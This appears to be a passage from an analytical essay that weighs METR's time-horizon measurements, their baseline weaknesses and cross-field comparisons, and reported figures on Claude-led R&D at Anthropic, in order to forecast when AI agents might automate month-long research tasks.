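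4. An agent with a long enough horizon can do research.

Kwa and colleagues argued that horizons on software tasks grow exponentially and extrapolated the trend for most of a decade. METR's later comparison of different fields offers the best support for the view that horizons differ between fields only in level, not in growth rate. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used to predict automated coding from time horizons but now doubts that any particular horizon amounts to automation.

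### Exponential growth on clean tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin disputes even the growth METR has already measured. The human times for the original HCAST tasks come from 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people METR found through its staff's professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most of them earned more by working slowly.

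Defenders of the chart usually reply that slow baseliners inflate the length of every task by about the same factor, which changes the horizons but not the doubling time. Witkin doubts that the factor is the same for every task. Specialists might be much faster than METR's baseliners on long tasks, but they have little room to be faster on very short ones. Correcting for this would compress the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time.

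Suppose specialists are no faster on one-minute tasks but five times faster on ten-hour tasks. The range from the shortest task to the longest then shrinks from 9.2 doublings to 6.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.8 months. Growth would be substantially slower, but it would still be exponential as long as the specialists' advantage rose smoothly with task length.

Some of the evidence Witkin cites suggests instead that the chart understates growth. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25 and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Removing that overhead would shorten the short tasks most and make growth look faster. In METR's repository, outsiders took more than 13 times as long as maintainers on the three five-minute repairs, but less than six times as long on the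 20-minute one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners, but if they did, that would also make the chart understate growth. Witkin is right that the baselines are weak, but nobody knows whether they make growth look too fast or too slow.

Witkin also estimates that models may have seen almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks, or their solutions, in training. This would distort the growth rate only if newer models gained more from that exposure than older ones. Barry's test without the public tasks suggests that most models gained little from them, though Opus 4.6 may be an exception.

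Scores on any benchmark can rank models, but they can't show how fast AI is improving, because a small step in score may stand for a huge gain in ability or for almost none. Time horizons have a similar problem. They are measured in hours of human work, and although ten hours is always twice five, Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for models.

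This rules out claims such as "models are twice as good as they were four months ago". It matters less for a forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks, which needs only the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours. The choice of scale still affects extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another. For tasks longer than half an hour, Nguyen and Fithian's measure of difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The two scales should therefore give similar forecasts up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest task in their data, but a month-long task is more than five times as long.

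### Whether growth will continue

Time horizons have grown for more than seven years, and their growth had not slowed by November 2026, which is the main reason to expect more. The main reason for doubt is that the inputs can't keep growing so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth in reinforcement learning to slow, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected the same for training compute and the number of human researchers.

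Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. If one new training method caused most of the speed-up, growth could fall back to its earlier rate once companies have got most of the gains from that method.

A common reply is that agents now do part of the research themselves, which could make up for slower growth in computing power and staff. In this argument the reply is circular, because it assumes that agents can speed up research, which the argument is meant to prove. It needs separate evidence of that speedup from inside an AI company.

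Time horizons could also grow faster than exponentially, for instance if agents get steadily better at recovering from their own errors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported strong disagreement about how much to expect this with growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. They noted that this disagreement can lead people who accept the same measurements to make vastly different predictions.

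### Level and growth rate in other fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR tested whether the software trend was unusual. It took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and some estimate of how long each task takes a person, and fitted the same kind of curve as before. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It used a different method for self-driving.

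| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software, competitive programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

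Software was in the middle of the first group, with a time horizon that doubled about every four months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Visual computer use is the best example of a field where time horizons are shorter but grow at a similar rate, and METR put it about two years behind the first group.

Only one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld, relies on screen images, and OSWorld published too few detailed results to estimate how fast time horizons on it are growing. METR also had too few fields with short time horizons to tell whether such fields catch up, keep pace or stagnate.

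None of these fields is open-ended research. Science questions and mathematics contests have known answers, and competitive programming has tests. METR pointed out that nearly all benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. People may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR said it didn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

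Self-driving is the only field in the comparison measured without a benchmark, and it improved much more slowly than the rest. A car's software is very different from a language model writing code, so this is little direct evidence about research. But it shows that growth rates can differ several-fold between fields.

A time horizon is also meaningful for a field only if longer tasks are harder for models. On video questions, the length of the video hardly affected success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1 did no worse on higher-paying jobs than on lower-paying ones. This surprised METR, because the jobs seemed to require skills similar to those tested in its own task suite. The length of a research project may be an equally poor guide to how hard it is for an agent.

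*WeirdML Time Horizons* comes closest to showing a trend for machine learning itself, with a single curve that fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 very well. But WeirdML's problems are scored automatically, and its human completion times are all estimates.

Time horizons may grow more slowly for research because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report. Epoch AI likewise warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as its own measures did. Naam argues that the gap is already widening, citing the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon.

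Supporters of a constant gap can reply that four months of data from one company is very little, and that companies keep finding ways to score qualities that once seemed impossible to score, such as whether maintainers would merge a change. Both are reasonable replies to the objections, but neither shows that research horizons double as often as software horizons. The constant gap has the least evidence of the four premises.

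### Three dates for a month of work

The forecast date for agents completing a month-long research task depends heavily on whether the trend extends to research. Suppose that the best agent has a horizon of 12 hours on clean tasks and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. It will reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, after log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, which take about 14 months. If the agent's horizon on research is ten times shorter, at 1.2 hours, it needs 7.1 doublings, or about 26 months. If the research horizon also takes twice as long to double, reaching 167 hours takes about 51 months.

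| Case | A month of work, starting from 12 hours | A year of work, starting from 12 hours | A month of work, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trend | 14 months | 27 months | 7 months |
| Ten times lower, same doubling time | 26 months | 39 months | 19 months |
| Ten times lower, doubling time twice as long | 51 months | 77 months | 39 months |

The 12-hour starting point, Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026, is illustrative, and the last column uses November's horizon of roughly 40 hours instead. The tenfold gap is also a guess, between Greenblatt's estimate of 2 to 3 times for random tasks inside AI companies and the 33 times in Naam's comparison for OpenAI. A doubling time of 7.2 months is close to the doubling time before 2024, when companies used little reinforcement learning, so it is plausible for work that a program can't score.

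The lower level adds a year to every date. The slower growth adds another two years to the date for month-long tasks, and more than three to the date for year-long tasks.

If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Every projected date then comes sooner, and a lower starting horizon causes a shorter delay because agents get through the missing doublings faster. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the ten-times-lower horizon would reach a month of work in about 19 months instead of 26. But if growth speeds up only on tasks where agents can easily check their work, the dates for research would change little.

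### From a longer horizon to faster research

Even a horizon measured on research tasks would not directly show how much research an agent could automate. Suppose that a laboratory's tasks range from 15 minutes to 1,000 hours of human work, with as many tasks of one to two hours as of 100 to 200 hours, and that an agent completes every task up to its horizon instantly and perfectly but none above it. The last column shows how much faster the laboratory's staff would finish all the work if they did only the tasks above the agent's horizon.

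| Agent's horizon | Share of tasks automated | Share of working hours automated | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 61% | 4% | 1.04 times |
| 80 hours | 70% | 8% | 1.09 times |
| 160 hours | 78% | 16% | 1.2 times |
| 320 hours | 86% | 32% | 1.5 times |
| 640 hours | 95% | 64% | 2.8 times |

Each doubling of the horizon adds about eight percentage points to the share of tasks that fall within it. It also doubles the share of hours those tasks account for, because most of the hours are in the longest tasks. But going from 40 to 80 hours makes research only about 5% faster, while going from 320 to 640 nearly doubles its speed. A real laboratory would have a different mix of tasks, and its agents would need time, money and supervision, but the effect of a doubling would still depend on what work was left for people.

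Kwa made a similar point about coding. If the rest of researchers' work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much more code they can produce, however fast coding becomes. For example, if coding used to take half their time, they can at most double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Lifland and colleagues had the same difficulty predicting when there would be an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their original model assumed that AI would reach this level at a particular time horizon. By August 2026 they were unsure which horizon that would be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers.

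Agents might not need as long a horizon as expected if they can divide up large projects. Cotra pointed out that teams routinely split projects that would take one person months or years, though nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job. If all long projects were collections of shorter jobs, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

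Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Cotra tentatively gives one example of a task that really does take a year, a mathematician struggling with a single hard conjecture. Many machine learning research problems probably fall between that and work that divides easily, since a team can run experiments in parallel but has to interpret the results as a whole before deciding what to try next.

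Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster people would have to work for the rate of AI progress to double. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the rate of progress.

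Researchers need computing power to test new methods, too. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With compute fixed, discovering better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more labour as the easier discoveries run out, and Cotra estimates the total at roughly ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. By the same formula, an AI that doubled researchers' speed would raise the rate of discovery by only 41%.

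Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd was sceptical of the fourfold gain Anthropic's researchers reported from Mythos Preview, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated their own gains.

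METR had trouble measuring the effect in later attempts, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Recent models seemed to speed developers up materially, but some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to make the work faster. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

### Research at Anthropic

The most direct figures on automated research come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimated that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on 90% or more of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

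According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate one assigned the level of automation.

A company's own models are not neutral judges of how much they contribute, and any shared tendency to overrate AI's role would inflate the result. The 26% also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how important that work is, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making any of the decisions that matter most to a new model.

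In these figures, automation follows time horizons only loosely. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown about threefold between February and August, while the share that Claude led grew at least 26-fold. This may be because a category of work moves from "collaborates" to "leads" in a single step. If many categories were just below the threshold in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them to "leads" at once.

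METR studied the effect on progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

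The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

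METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

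The conclusion is also narrower than some press coverage suggests. METR's estimate covers scores on well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely those scores track wider abilities. AP (2026), by contrast, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Bot Mutiny mentions briefly that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This may be the most important finding for the argument about research. Agents seem to have sped up research a good deal while people still did, or at least directed, its most important parts. This supports a weaker form of the fourth premise, that agents with long horizons on clean tasks can be very useful to researchers well before they can replace them.

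### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of time horizons have been both too low and too high, even over a single year. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. That soon looked much too low, because in February Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The time horizon in November was roughly 40 hours, so the second forecast looks too high, though METR's error bars are wide.

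Most forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Less than three months before METR's study, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. METR's estimates imply that AI contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

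*AI 2027*, published in 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times longer than those on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google.

Yet the AI Futures Project now believes the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the same scenario. If both are right, today's agents must help researchers far more than agents of their ability do in the scenario. Alternatively, METR's estimate of the speed-up may be too high.

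Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) was published five days after METR's study. All the forecasters in it expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Before the study, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecasters used several methods to reach the new dates.

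| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimated speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | late 2027 |
| Speed-ups reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

None of the three simple extrapolations starts from a time horizon. The methods' similar results are also less independent than the table suggests, because most of the methods depend on METR's study or on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues called the study the biggest single influence on their new dates, although they, like everyone outside METR and Anthropic, could not see its most informative evidence. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and did not firmly establish why their previous model had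 been so far off.

Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation Mowshowitz quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and to be plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The two published figures, less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, fit very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches about 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches more than 90%. Anthropic's next few measurements should show which forecast is closer and whether Claude has begun to do any of the work without supervision.
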